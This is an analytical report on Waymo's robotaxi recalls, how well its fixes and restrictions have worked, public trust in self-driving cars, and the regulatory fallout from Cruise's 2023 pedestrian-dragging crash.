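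Since 16 June 2025, federal rules no longer require companies to report most crashes with no injuries and damage of $1,000 or less. This helps the comparison with human drivers by removing many trivial scrapes. But companies must still report a minor crash if their own car struck something or no other vehicle was involved, so they must report $500 of damage when a robotaxi hits another car but may not have to when the other car hits the robotaxi. No human crash records follow that rule, which makes minor crashes harder to compare, so Waymo has stopped publishing a comparison that covers crashes of all severities. Comparisons of crashes with injuries or airbag deployments are unaffected.

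Teoh and colleagues had to reduce 1,692 overlapping federal records to 977 separate incidents and then read the descriptions one by one. They say this can't continue as fleets grow. They want NHTSA to require mileage by month and location, mark one main record for each crash, use the same injury scale as the police, and stop companies from redacting whole descriptions. They also want the records to distinguish remote driving from remote assistance. With those changes, a researcher could check every company's injury record within days of each data release, and a sudden rise in injuries after a software update would be much easier to notice.

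## Correcting a failure across the whole fleet

Shared software can spread one mistake across a fleet, but it also makes the fix easier to deliver. Many owners of ordinary cars never respond to a recall notice, whereas Waymo owns its whole fleet and can update every car within about two weeks.

A recall of this kind is a formal notice to NHTSA of a safety defect and its remedy, filed as one step in a longer procedure. It doesn't usually take cars off the road, and a company may file it after the repair is complete.

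| Step | What the operator does | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Finds the event in its own logs, or hears about it from outside | Nobody notices a failure that did no harm |
| Judge recurrence | Searches for similar events and replays the scene with variations | The team takes a shared fault for a one-off |
| Restrict | Keeps cars away from the places, hours or weather where the failure can happen | The limits miss some dangerous places, or push cars onto riskier roads |
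| Find the cause | Traces the decision back through the software and any remote assistance | The team stops at the first cause that fits |
| Change the software | Alters a rule or retrains a network | The change works only in scenes like those in the log |
| Test for side effects | Reruns its tests on everything else | Two features that work separately fail together |
| Notify the regulator | Files the defect, the chronology and the remedy | The notice covers one cause of a hazard that has several |
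| Verify on the road | Compares failures per encounter before and after the change | The team counts failures but not encounters |

Suppose a reviewer finds a recording of a robotaxi that pulled out past a worker's STOP paddle. If the cars encounter a paddle every 5,000 miles, a fleet driving 4 million miles a week encounters about 800 a week. One failure among 800 is consistent with a long-run average between one every nine months and more than five a week, so the team can't tell from the count alone whether the failure was a fluke. The team learns more by replaying the scene in simulation with different sun angles, workers and gaps in traffic. If the car fails in many of these variations, other cars in the fleet could soon make the same mistake.

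### A quick restriction or a lasting repair

Koopman argues that every edge case calls for both an operational response and an engineering one. The operational response is usually a restriction, which can take effect within hours, while a software repair takes weeks. Suppose a failure happens three times a week and the repair takes eight weeks. Without a restriction, the failure would happen about 24 more times before the repair. A restriction that starts after one day and prevents 90% of the failures would cut that to about three.

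How well a restriction works depends on whether the operator can predict where or when the failure will happen. A freeway's location is fixed, and school buses run at known hours. Floods are harder to predict because the operator has to rely on forecasts. A police officer can start directing traffic at any junction, so only stopping the service would rule out a misread hand signal.

Restrictions also have side effects. A car that can't use the freeway takes surface streets, which have more crashes per mile, and the trip usually takes longer. The driverless cars stop gathering evidence about the failure, so the operator has to send out test drivers to check its repair. Once the embarrassing incidents stop, managers may also feel less pressure to finish the repair. Even so, if the failure could kill someone and the operator can tell where it will happen, the operator should restrict the cars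 first and look for the cause afterwards.

### School buses in Austin

Waymo's school bus failures began as a side effect of a software update. The company had designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. On 20 August 2025, it released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do, and most of the fleet was using it by mid-September. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the new software could classify a car stopped for a school bus as being in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

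Each feature seems reasonable on its own. A test in which a bus kept its stop arm out for a full minute might have revealed the problem before release.

Waymo's monitoring found the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then passed it. On 17 October, media reports led NHTSA to open an investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo's engineers identified the cause that month, and on 30 October its Field Safety Committee approved a fix outside the normal release schedule. Every affected car had the fix by 17 November, 56 days after the first known case. Waymo linked the fault to 12 citations and no collisions.

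With the fix, a car stays stopped for a school bus even when it would otherwise move out of another vehicle's way. This was better than deleting the older feature that moves cars out of the way, because without it more cars could have blocked buses and other priority vehicles.

The Austin school district soon wrote to Waymo listing 19 violations, five of them after the company said it had fixed the fault, according to The Robot Report. Some of those five may have involved cars without the update, which took 12 days to reach the whole fleet. But the district later wrote in a memo that cars had repeated the offence days after the update, according to Engadget's *NTSB will investigate why Waymo's robotaxis are illegally passing school buses*.

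The district asked Waymo to stop driving during pickup and drop-off times. On 24 November, an NHTSA official asked the company whether it had done so or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo announced a recall on 5 December but refused to suspend service because it believed its fixes were sufficient (Axios, 2025, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*). It filed the recall, which covered 3,067 cars, on 10 December.

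Waymo was wrong to refuse the pause. Even at four hours each school day, it would have covered only 20 of the week's 168 hours, in one city. Waymo could have lifted it once the cars had passed enough supervised tests with real buses.

Koopman notes that the district's attempt to help train the cars also failed. More recordings of buses could help a car recognise flashing lights and stop arms. They would help less if the car recognises the bus but gives another rule priority, and not at all if a remote assistant gives it a wrong answer.

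A wrong answer from remote assistance led to the violation on 12 January 2026, described in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

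Six vehicles passed the stopped bus, five of them with human drivers. This lends some support to Waymo's argument that human drivers also often break this law. Four of the five passed before the assistant answered, which might have made the bus look inactive on video. The Waymo was heading east about half an hour after sunrise on a clear morning, so low sun may also have made the lights hard to see. The NTSB hasn't determined a probable cause.

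The car stopped and asked for help, as it should when it isn't sure, but one wrong answer was enough to send it past the bus. Because passing wrongly could kill a child and an unnecessary wait delays the trip by a minute, it would make sense to require a second assistant to confirm a "No" after watching the last half-minute of video, or to keep the car still until the bus moves off.

Violations continued, and by mid-January the district had counted about two dozen, none involving a collision, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). Another Waymo passed a bus on 25 March while children were boarding, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus*.

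On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall fixed the defect, covering 2,895 cars. NHTSA reported that most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the fix. It keeps the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Austin's early figures don't show such a majority. At least 14 of the first two dozen violations there happened before the date when, according to the school district, Waymo claimed to have fixed the fault. NHTSA must therefore be counting later incidents, incidents elsewhere, or both.

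Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but a car gets a citation only if a camera or an officer records the violation, and the period includes the summer holidays.

The November repair may well have removed the fault that Waymo described, but the hazard of robotaxis passing stopped school buses remained. Koopman also concludes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall didn't fully address the problem.

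### Flooded roads

Waymo responded much faster after an empty car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road on 20 April 2026. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. That day, Waymo restricted driving when and where faster roads were more likely to flood. Four days later, its Safety Board decided to recall 3,791 cars, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

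The filing describes the defect as follows: on higher-speed roads, the car may slow down for floodwater but not stop. Since the car slows, the problem is how it responds to the water, not whether it detects it. The filing doesn't explain the design, but the car may keep going because stopping in a fast lane risks a crash from behind. If so, the repair has to weigh that risk against the danger of driving into the water.

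The restriction works through weather-related controls and changes to the cars' maps. It should keep cars away from a low-lying road during a storm, but it doesn't cover flooding from a burst water main on a dry afternoon. It may also leave out a road that has never flooded before.

Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the notice on 6 May. In its reply, NHTSA marked the remedy as "not supplied" and required an amended report. The filing doesn't show how well the restriction worked, because it gives no figures for how often cars met flooded roads before or after it. It does show that a company can limit its cars' exposure to a hazard on the day of the first event, even if the permanent repair takes much longer.

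### Freeway construction zones

Freeway construction zones were the most serious test of Waymo's repairs. In Phoenix, one car drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone on 11 April 2026, and five did the same on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars recognised and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. The next day, Waymo restricted freeway driving again until it could find and address the root causes. These dates come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the notice for the June recall of 3,871 cars.

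According to the notice, the cars could enter construction zones at speed because they failed to recognise the zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. A passenger in one of the Bay Area cars told The Washington Times (2026) that the car "started freaking out" as the lanes merged. A planner that scores possible paths could send the car into a construction zone if it penalises a close merge more than driving between cones. Raising the penalty for crossing cones would help, but if the penalty is too high, the car may stay in its lane while a truck moves into it. The team therefore also has to test scenes in which crossing the cones is safer.

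Waymo's update improved the recognition of construction zones and gave them more weight relative to other hazards. It also made the cars slow down when they detected that they might be in one. Slowing down can reduce the harm even after a car has entered a zone by mistake, because a car has 71% less kinetic energy at 35 mph than at 65 mph. Outside the driving software, Waymo got better at identifying planned closures and gave remote assistants more ability to help a car that entered one.

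Waymo began installing the update on 16 June, resumed some freeway driving on 25 June, and had updated every car by 29 June. The failure recurred before the end of the year. According to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), Waymo's recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) singled out two events. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that three cars entered an active closure on US 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. These may be among the eight, or they may be the three that Waymo dates to 9 November.

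The other event happened on 6 November on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, where highway patrol cars were running a traffic break, holding back all the lanes to slow the traffic behind them. A Waymo tried to pass them and briefly drove onto the shoulder, and an officer swerved in front of it to make it slow down. The June update had improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles, but only when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone. If there were no roadworks near the traffic break, that improvement wouldn't have applied.

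On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. It called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working. The ban became public on 17 November, and around then Waymo paused freeway rides in its other markets too. Waymo continued testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

California's order covered only roads in that state, but the fault was in software that also drove cars in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Waymo should have paused freeway driving everywhere as soon as the October entries showed that the June repair had failed. In the spring, it had restricted freeway driving on its own initiative, once within a day. In the autumn, California's ban came 41 days after the new series began, and the nationwide pause followed roughly six days later.

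Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, each covering 4,488 cars. One concerns "unusual circumstances" in which a car may enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these events. At the end of November it had no final remedy and was keeping driverless cars off freeways in the interim. Before they can return in California, the DMV wants proof that they can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, but it hasn't given a timetable.

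### An officer out of sight

The other November recall concerns junctions where police or other emergency staff direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked the officer. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed the recall.

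As in the Tempe and San Francisco crashes, the software probably had vital information and stopped using it a few seconds later. When an officer tells a human driver to wait, the driver keeps waiting even if a bus passes between them. The car needs to treat the instruction as in force until the officer changes it or has clearly left.

This repair also needs to be tested for the opposite failure. A car that retains an officer's instruction for too long will sit at the junction after the officer has left, and may block the next ambulance. Late November was too early to judge whether the update had worked, because cars don't often encounter officers directing traffic.

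### Does the procedure work?

The table compares the five failures. The times for software repairs run from the first known event until every car had the update.

| Failure | First known event | Restriction | Software repair | Same hazard afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School buses | 22 September 2025 | Waymo refused the district's request | 56 days | Yes, within days, according to the district |
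| Flooded roads | 20 April 2026 | Same day | Pending on 6 May | Not shown in the filing |
| Construction zones | 11 April 2026 | After the events of 19 April, and again on 19 May | 79 days | Yes, from October |
| Closed freeway lanes | October 2026 | 11 November in California, about 17 November elsewhere | Pending at the end of November | Driverless cars are off freeways |
| Hand signals | A collision, date not given | Not practical | Complete on 6 November 2026 | Too early to judge |

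A defender of Waymo could argue that the procedure catches faults before anyone gets hurt. Waymo found the first school bus case through its own monitoring, and it restricted driving on the day of the flood. Neither the school bus violations in Austin nor the autumn freeway entries led to a reported collision. Waymo also has a good overall crash record, which these faults have barely affected.

The number of recalls isn't strong evidence against this view, because a growing fleet meets more rare situations, and a company that reports every fault will have more recalls than one that reports few. *Waymo Llc Safety Recalls*, a tally of NHTSA data, lists six between 2024 and August 2026, and the two in November bring the total to eight. Five of them came within a year.

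The absence of injuries is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If one illegal pass in 100 hit a child, two dozen passes would still have a 79% chance of hitting nobody. Two dozen passes without a collision show, with 95% confidence, only that the risk is below about 12% per pass. For the 11 freeway entries, the limit is about 24% per entry. No sensible operator would accept a risk near either limit, and Koopman warns that luck doesn't scale.

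The opposing view is that Waymo's repairs don't generalise. The school bus and construction zone repairs both reached every car, but each hazard recurred. The June update addressed more than one cause and added a general precaution, yet cars were entering closed lanes again by October.

The violation on 12 January had a different cause from the earlier failures, because it followed an assistant's wrong answer. The autumn freeway entries may also have had different causes. But if new causes keep producing the same dangerous act even though every repair works, Waymo is fixing rare failures one at a time and needs a safeguard that doesn't depend on the cause. For example, a separate check could hold the car whenever a stop arm is out, even if the planner or an assistant concludes that it can go.

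The public evidence suggests that Waymo's quick restrictions, at least when the company chooses to use them, work considerably better than its lasting repairs. The repairs may still have helped, because a hazard can return at a much lower rate than before.

### What data would settle it

NHTSA found that most school bus incidents came after the repair, but the period after it was also much longer, so the weekly rate may still have fallen. Roughly nine school weeks passed between the wide release of the faulty software and the completed repair. If NHTSA counted incidents until early November 2026, the period after the repair was about 35 school weeks. If just over half of the incidents came in that period, the weekly rate would have fallen by almost three-quarters, and the rate per car by even more if the fleet had grown. If 90% did, the weekly rate would have more than doubled.

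The most useful missing figure is how many stopped school buses the cars encountered. In this invented example, 25 violations after a repair could mean that the repair worked or that it failed, depending on that number.

| | Before the repair | After, if it worked | After, if it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped buses met | 20,000 | 250,000 | 25,000 |
| Illegal passes | 20 | 25 | 25 |
| Passes per 10,000 buses | 10 | 1 | 10 |

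Waymo could calculate such rates by having people or a separate program review every encounter with a stopped bus or a freeway closure, including those without a citation. It should calculate them separately for each software version and city, because a fix that works in Austin may not work elsewhere. Publishing the cause of each later failure would show whether the original fault remained or a new one had produced the same result.

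The company should also decide in advance how much driving it needs to verify a repair. If its cars illegally passed one stopped school bus in 1,000 before the repair, they would need about 3,000 encounters without a violation to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate had fallen at all. Showing a tenfold fall would take about 30,000 encounters without a violation. A fleet that met 100 stopped school buses each school day would need six school weeks to reach 3,000 encounters and well over a year to reach 30,000.

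The DMV could make such figures a condition of lifting its freeway ban. It could require Waymo to drive past a set number of real closures with test drivers on board and to report every time a car tried to enter one. The roads and closure layouts would have to be ones that Waymo hadn't used to develop the repair.

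## Keeping public trust after a rare failure

In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. Within six weeks, Cruise had recalled all 950 of its robotaxis to fix their software, but it never again carried passengers without a human driver. Fixing the software isn't enough to persuade regulators to restore a permit, or residents to accept the cars on their street.

### Why people remember one crash

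Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) point out in *How safe is safe enough?* that about 37,000 people died on US roads in 2018, but none of those deaths got nearly as much attention as the one in Tempe involving Uber's test car. One reason is that people judge how likely something is by how easily they can recall an example, and a new kind of crash makes the news while uneventful rides go unnoticed. The researchers expect each new kind of crash, such as the first collision between two driverless cars, to draw the same attention.

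Another reason may be betrayal aversion, an especially strong reaction to harm from something meant to protect people. In earlier research that Shariff and colleagues describe, participants preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of failing to one with a 1% chance of failing and a 0.01% chance of causing harm, even though the second was clearly better overall. Robotaxi companies advertise their cars as safer than human drivers, so people can see a crash as a broken promise.

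There is some evidence that crashes change public opinion. In surveys by the American Automobile Association (AAA), the share of Americans too afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63% in October 2017 to 73% in April 2018. Between the two surveys, deaths involving Uber's and Tesla's systems made headlines. The rise is probably too large to be sampling error, but without a comparison group, nobody can be sure that the crashes caused it. According to Insurance Journal (2019), AAA's Greg Brannon suggested that attention to such incidents might be keeping fear high, but that people might also be afraid of the unknown.

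### How safe people say the cars must be

Shariff and colleagues asked a nationally representative sample of 1,745 Americans how safe a ride-hailing car would have to be, compared with an average driver, before they would ride in it. Half answered about a self-driving car and half about a human driver. Only 11% would accept a self-driving car that had 10% fewer crashes, the threshold that saved the most lives in RAND's model of early launch. The median respondent thought 66% of crashes would disappear if everyone drove the way they did, and people who rated their own driving more highly wanted the car to be safer.

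A second survey, of 896 people, gave similar results. The third study tested whether people make these high demands because they overrate their own driving. On average, its 1,925 participants wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers, but a human driver to be safer than only 68%, a difference of about half a standard deviation. The researchers told half the participants that most people overrate themselves. Those participants then rated their own driving lower and demanded less of human drivers, but their demands on self-driving cars didn't clearly change. Overconfidence is therefore probably not the main reason people hold self-driving cars to a stricter standard.

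The exact thresholds are less reliable. Participants in the second survey answered with the percentage of drivers a car should be safer than, but the examples in the question described cars that were "10% safer". Being safer than 79% of drivers is different from having 79% fewer crashes, and some participants may have confused the two.

Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, used a less direct method with 499 people in China. They randomly assigned each person to judge either human driving or self-driving cars. Each person saw a series of risks, such as one death a year per 10,000 people, and said whether they would accept each one. The researchers compared the death rates that equal shares of the two groups would accept, and found that self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human driving.

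Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea. For deaths, the cars had to be 5.5 times as safe there, compared with 4.7 times in China, and for injuries 4.0 times, compared with 2.4. They also asked 273 Korean students to rate their willingness to ride in a taxi from 1 to 10. A human-driven taxi scored 6.1 and an equally safe self-driving one 4.6. The type of taxi accounted for about 9% of the variation in willingness and 34% of the variation in fear.

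When another 120 Koreans rated a self-driving taxi that was five times as safe, their willingness to ride was no longer clearly lower than for the human-driven one. They still reported more fear (5.4 compared with 3.5). A sample of 120 could easily be too small to detect a modest difference in willingness, but the result suggests that people may be willing to ride in a self-driving taxi even if it still frightens them.

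The risk people say they will accept can also differ a lot from the risk they take. Half of the Korean respondents would accept human driving only if its death rate were at most about an eighth of the real one, but most of them presumably still travel by road. The ratio of the death rate people would accept from self-driving cars to the one they would accept from human drivers is probably more informative than either limit alone.

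By that ratio, Waymo should already have won many people over. Its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark, making them 5.6 times as safe by that measure, although its record on deaths is still inconclusive. Some people may not know or believe these figures, but others seem to object to something besides the crash rate. hi-tech.ua's *Robotaxis still not mainstream* reports that 53% of the 2,081 people in a March 2026 survey were unwilling to use robotaxis, and that trust stayed limited even when the survey described the cars as completely safe.

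### Who gets the blame

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people to assign blame for invented crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. On a 100-point scale, participants gave the machine or its maker 75.6 points when the car had no human driver, but 59.5 when a human supervisor had also failed to act. A company that removes the safety driver therefore also removes someone who would have shared the blame.

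When both the human and the machine made a mistake, participants blamed the human more. The gap was about 17 points in the first two studies, but only 2.6 in a nationally representative sample of 2,000 people who read realistic news articles about the crash. The Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver* (2021) found the opposite for partly automated cars, with people blaming the automation and its manufacturer more than the driver. It is therefore unclear whom people blame most when control is shared.

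When a robotaxi crashes, there is no driver to share the blame. In *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles?*, 396 participants put little blame on the users of fully autonomous cars and a lot on manufacturers and the government. They blamed the government more when the crash was severe, which gives regulators a reason to respond firmly to such crashes.

The double standard also seems to apply when a car breaks a traffic rule for a good reason. *Should AI be allowed to break the law?* (Zhang, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues) reports three experiments comparing human and automated drivers making the same discretionary manoeuvres, such as crossing a solid line to let an ambulance pass. Participants blamed the automated car more and trusted it less when the manoeuvre was illegal. For legal manoeuvres, the difference depended on how urgent the situation was. An operator that lets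 its cars break a rule to avoid danger should therefore be ready to explain the decision.

Even a crash that somebody else causes can hurt the operator. *Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability* found that after such a crash, people notice that the occupant wasn't in control and imagine what might have happened otherwise. This matters for Waymo because other drivers started most of its injury crashes. Waymo should publish what its car did in these cases too, including whether the car could have avoided the crash.

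### Riders and everyone else

Few Americans have ridden in a robotaxi. The Pew Research Center put the share at 5% (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*), while Batur and Pendyala put it at 7% in *America meets the self-driving car*. Gallup found about 10%, according to Gizmodo. The table compares these and other recent surveys. The older figures for riders come from ITS Digest's *Most Consumers Have Positive Experience with Robotaxis*, which covers a study by the market research company JD Power. JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026) is more recent but doesn't separate riders from others. The AAA figures come from F&I and Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025) and Kelley Blue Book's *Survey*.

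| Survey | People asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 5,119 US adults | 23% at least somewhat comfortable riding, 71% not |
| Batur and Pendyala, February–March 2026 | 8,567 US adults | Comfortable riding alone: 72% of past riders, 21% of others |
| JD Power, April 2026 | 2,898 US vehicle owners | Fewer than one in four comfortable riding |
| AAA, January 2025 | 888 US adults | 61% afraid to ride, 13% trusting |
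| JD Power, August 2024 | Riders and non-riders in five robotaxi cities, and a national sample | Confident riding: 76% of riders, 34% of non-riders in those cities, 20% nationally |

People who already trust self-driving taxis are more likely to book one, so riders' greater trust doesn't show that riding builds trust. In Batur and Pendyala's survey, about 25% of adults feel comfortable with the cars, but comfortable riders make up only about 5% of adults, so all of them could have felt that way before their first trip. Among non-riders in robotaxi cities, 34% feel comfortable, which suggests that seeing the cars every day may help, but those cities may also have more people who like new technology. An operator could test whether riding builds trust by offering free rides to a random half of a group of volunteers and surveying everyone before and after.

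Having robotaxis nearby doesn't always lead people to use them. Waymo has hundreds of cars in Los Angeles County, but only 5% of 1,280 residents surveyed there between February and May 2026 had recently used a driverless ride service, and most doubted its safety, according to MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026).

Trust also depends on what is at stake. JD Power found that 54% of people had high trust in a self-driving car to pick up food, but only 31% to carry children. InsideEVs reported that about 30% of parents in Waymo's service areas would let their children ride in a robotaxi. In those areas, 56% of women were more worried about the technology than about harassment by a human driver, compared with 69% elsewhere.

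### Did opinion move after particular incidents?

The Cruise crash doesn't seem to have caused a lasting fall in national confidence. JD Power's index of comfort with self-driving vehicles was 37 out of 100 in July 2023, before the crash, and 39 in both 2024 and 2026. JD Power has added a category to the index since 2023, so the small rise may not reflect greater comfort.

JD Power's *Most Consumers Not Embracing Robotaxis in Their Community* (2023) reported that only 27% of non-riders in Phoenix and San Francisco felt comfortable sharing the road with robotaxis. Readers could easily mistake this for an effect of the crash because the report came out 17 days afterward, but JD Power had collected the answers in July, before the crash.

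Kelley Blue Book reports that AAA surveys found 54% of Americans were afraid of self-driving cars in 2021 and 66% in 2024. Too much happened in those three years to attribute the rise to any one event. The share fell to 61% in January 2025, but that drop could be chance, because each survey had a margin of error of about four points.

Opinion of a company can also fall while demand for its service rises. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (October 2026) found that Americans' impression of Waymo had declined while more of them were considering using it. Waymo had a series of recalls and investigations that year but also opened in more cities, so the people who thought less of it may not be the ones who had started considering it. An operator that measures trust only by bookings would miss the decline.

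To measure the effect of one incident, a company needs regular surveys in the affected city and in a similar city. Suppose the share of people comfortable with self-driving taxis falls from 40% to 33% in the first city and from 38% to 36% in the second. The incident seems to have reduced the share by five percentage points. But with 1,000 people in each of the four surveys, the standard error of that estimate is about three points, so the difference could be due to chance.

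### How Cruise lost its permits

The Cruise crash damaged trust mostly among regulators. The day after the crash, Cruise staff met officials from several agencies and played a video. California's DMV later said that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that nobody mentioned that the car had then moved again with the woman underneath. The DMV learned of the second movement from another agency, asked for the full video and received it on 13 October. Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole video.

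Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that Cruise hired, concluded that staff had tried to play the full video but that a poor internet connection had probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly. The staff knew about the dragging but didn't mention it because they had planned to rely on the video to show it. Cruise also gave reporters an account and footage that left out the dragging. The law firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, among other things.

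The DMV suspended Cruise's permits because it considered the cars unsafe and believed that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety, and the later penalties were all for disclosure failures.

| Date | Event | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2023 | DMV suspends Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment | – |
| 26 October 2023 | Cruise stops driverless service nationwide | – |
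| June 2024 | Settlement with the California Public Utilities Commission over withheld information | $112,500 |
| 30 September 2024 | NHTSA consent order over crash reports that left out the dragging | $1.5 million |
| 14 November 2024 | Agreement with federal prosecutors, in which Cruise admits submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation | $500,000 |
| 10 December 2024 | GM stops funding Cruise's robotaxi business | Over $10 billion already spent |

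The three penalties total about $2.1 million, or roughly 0.02% of what GM had spent on Cruise. Losing the permits was far more damaging. Cruise's chief executive resigned in November 2023, and the company cut about a quarter of its staff the next month. When GM withdrew, it cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business. The crash doesn't fully explain that decision, but more than a year without a driverless service must have made both problems worse.

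Full disclosure might not have prevented the suspension, since the DMV also objected to how the car behaved. But it would have removed the grounds for all three financial penalties, and Cruise could have spent the following year proving its repair worked instead of answering questions about its honesty.

### Responding to the next failure

An operator should first stop the hazard. Cruise kept its driverless cars running in California for three weeks after the crash. The morning after the crash, it could have ordered every car to stay still after contact with a pedestrian until a remote assistant had checked. If it couldn't make that change quickly, it should have paused the service.

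Next, the operator should give regulators the complete record as files, with a written summary that begins with the worst known fact. Cruise's summary could have begun, "Our car hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet." Regulators would then not have had to rely on a video call to understand what happened. The operator should also keep a list of what each agency received, and correct any mistake in writing as soon as it finds one.

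Company lawyers may resist early admissions because a victim could use them in court. Marchant and Bazzi (2020) conclude in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability* that manufacturers are right to worry about what juries will do. That is a good reason not to speculate in public about causes, but it doesn't justify leaving a known fact out of a report to a regulator.

Once the operator knows the cause of a failure, it should publish the cause, the repair, and a way for others to check that the repair works. If the investigation will take months, the operator can publish a dated list of what it knows and what it is still investigating. Waymo quickly published its account of the Santa Monica collision, but it should also have stated that its comparison with a modelled human driver did not consider what speed a human would have chosen.

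Shariff and colleagues suggest that companies may be wrong to make safety their main selling point, because big promises make later failures look like betrayals. An operator can avoid this by publishing its crash rate, the uncertainty in that rate, and the number of serious injuries, without implying that its cars will never hurt anyone. Keeping quiet about safety would be worse, because people outside the company need those figures to judge the service.

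Finally, the operator should accept an outside review that it doesn't control. The report Cruise commissioned from Quinn Emanuel was unusually critical for a review of that kind, but it found that the evidence didn't establish an intent to mislead regulators. Ten months later, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. A regulator or another independent body should choose the reviewers, give them access to the logs and staff, and publish their findings without the company's approval.

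### Police, fire crews and disabled passengers

Police officers and firefighters have to deal with robotaxis when a street is already disrupted, as in San Francisco's power cut. A low average crash rate does little for them if the car in front of them won't move. Zhang and colleagues describe a Waymo in Phoenix in 2023 that didn't follow a police officer's instruction to detour around a parade. Traffic stopped, and neither the officer nor the passengers knew what to do.

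To earn these groups' trust, an operator should let them help design its tests and should publish how quickly its staff answer emergency calls and clear blocked roads. After an incident, the operator should contact the crews involved before it publishes an account, because they may have seen something the car didn't record.

Disabled passengers can gain more from robotaxis than most people, and also lose more when a service fails. A blind passenger can travel alone without the risk of a driver refusing their guide dog. A wheelchair user gains nothing from the service unless the car has a ramp and a way to secure the chair. If the service shuts down for a month, someone who can drive takes their own car, but a blind passenger may have to cancel medical appointments.

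Small errors can also matter more to disabled passengers. A drop-off on the wrong side of the road is an annoyance for most people but can be dangerous for someone who can't see the traffic. If a car stops in a live lane, a passenger who uses a wheelchair may have no way to get out. Operators should therefore test emergency exits and support calls with disabled passengers before launch. If it is safe to wait, they should also arrange other transport for these passengers before suspending a service.

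### Is distrust a mistake?

One could call it a mistake because people are just as badly hurt whether a person or a computer was driving. *Judging Autonomous Vehicles* makes this point and adds that a sensible transport system minimises the cost of accidents however they happen. If fear of robotaxis keeps people in more dangerous cars, some of them will die as a result. In a YouGov poll, 39% of people expected driverless cars to make roads less safe, and only 19% expected them to make roads safer. The pessimists appear to be wrong about injuries in the cities where Waymo has a long record.

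One strange failure can reasonably change a resident's trust more than millions of uneventful miles. Suppose a sound fleet has one bizarre failure per billion miles, while a fleet with a hidden weakness has one every 10 million miles. A resident starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the local fleet has the weakness. After 5 million uneventful miles, the resident should lower that estimate only to about 6%. If a bizarre failure then happens, the resident should raise it to about 87%, because such a failure is 100 times as likely in a fleet with the weakness. The same failure would barely change a good estimate of the fleet's ordinary crash rate.

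A company that hides an important fact about a failure makes the loss of trust worse, because it gives people a reason to doubt the good figures it reports too. Most surveys ask about driverless cars in general, so their answers can include distrust of companies whose crash rates outsiders can't check. People who distrust those companies aren't ignoring the evidence.

People also distrust self-driving taxis because the cars put even those who don't ride in them at risk. Batur and Pendyala found that only 22% of Americans feel comfortable walking or cycling near a self-driving car. Three-quarters want communities to have a say in how AI is used in transport. People who have ridden in the cars want this just as much as those who haven't, which suggests that the demand doesn't come only from unfamiliarity.

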